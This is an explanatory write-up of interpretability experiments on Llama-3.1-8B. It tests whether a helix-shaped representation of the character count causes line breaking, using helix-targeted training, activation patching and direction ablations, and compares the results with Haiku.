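If the helix causes good line breaking, a more regular helix should improve it. Todd and colleagues tested this by adding a small set of trainable weights to the first six layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained these weights to move the average activation for each count towards its place on an ideal helix, in three residual-stream directions identified by probes. The training loss did not depend on the model's predictions. For comparison, they trained a second set of weights to predict the next token in wrapped text.

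| Model | Average error in characters | Fit to the ideal helix (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.5 | 0.69 |
| Trained on the helix | 7.3 | 0.93 |
| Trained on the task | 4.6 | 0.73 |

Training on the helix nearly halved the error. But training on the task reduced it further while barely improving the helix, so a more regular helix isn't necessary for better line breaking.

Todd and colleagues then copied the improved helix into the original model, replacing only its activations in those three directions. The error fell from 13.5 to 12.9, about a tenth of the improvement from training, so most of the improvement must have come from changes outside the helix. Copying the activations in the 1,024 directions where the two models differed most recovered about two-thirds of the improvement.

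One reason may be that the model mainly uses directions other than the probes' three. A probe finds directions from which the count can be read, but later layers may read it from others. Deleting the probes' directions had little effect on lines of up to 150 characters, whereas deleting the three main PCA components raised the error at that width from 7.6 to 22.5.

Other training targets also worked almost as well as the helix:

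| Training target | Average error in characters |
|---|---|
| Ideal helix, in the probes' directions | 7.3 |
| The count itself, read by one probe | 7.9 |
| Evenly spaced points on a line | 8.4 |
| The model's own curve, enlarged | 9.0 |
| Ideal helix, in three random directions | 10.6 |
| Ideal helix, in the main PCA directions | 13.2 |

A straight-line target achieved more than four-fifths of the helix's improvement, and even a helix in random directions achieved nearly half. Much of the benefit seems to come from making the early layers keep a more accurate count, whatever shape represents it. The model trained with the straight-line target may still have stored the count on a curve, because the target controlled only one direction and the curve could remain in the others.

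An ideal helix helped least in the PCA directions, which are also where deletion does the most damage. Todd and colleagues got better results by enlarging the model's own curve in those directions, with an error of 9.6 that fell to 7.8 when they enlarged it further. The later layers seem to be adapted to the irregular curve they developed with, so replacing it with a perfect helix helps little. In Llama, then, there is strong evidence that the count causes line breaks, but weak evidence that its helical shape does. The evidence for the shape is better in Haiku, because its boundary heads work by rotating one curve onto another.
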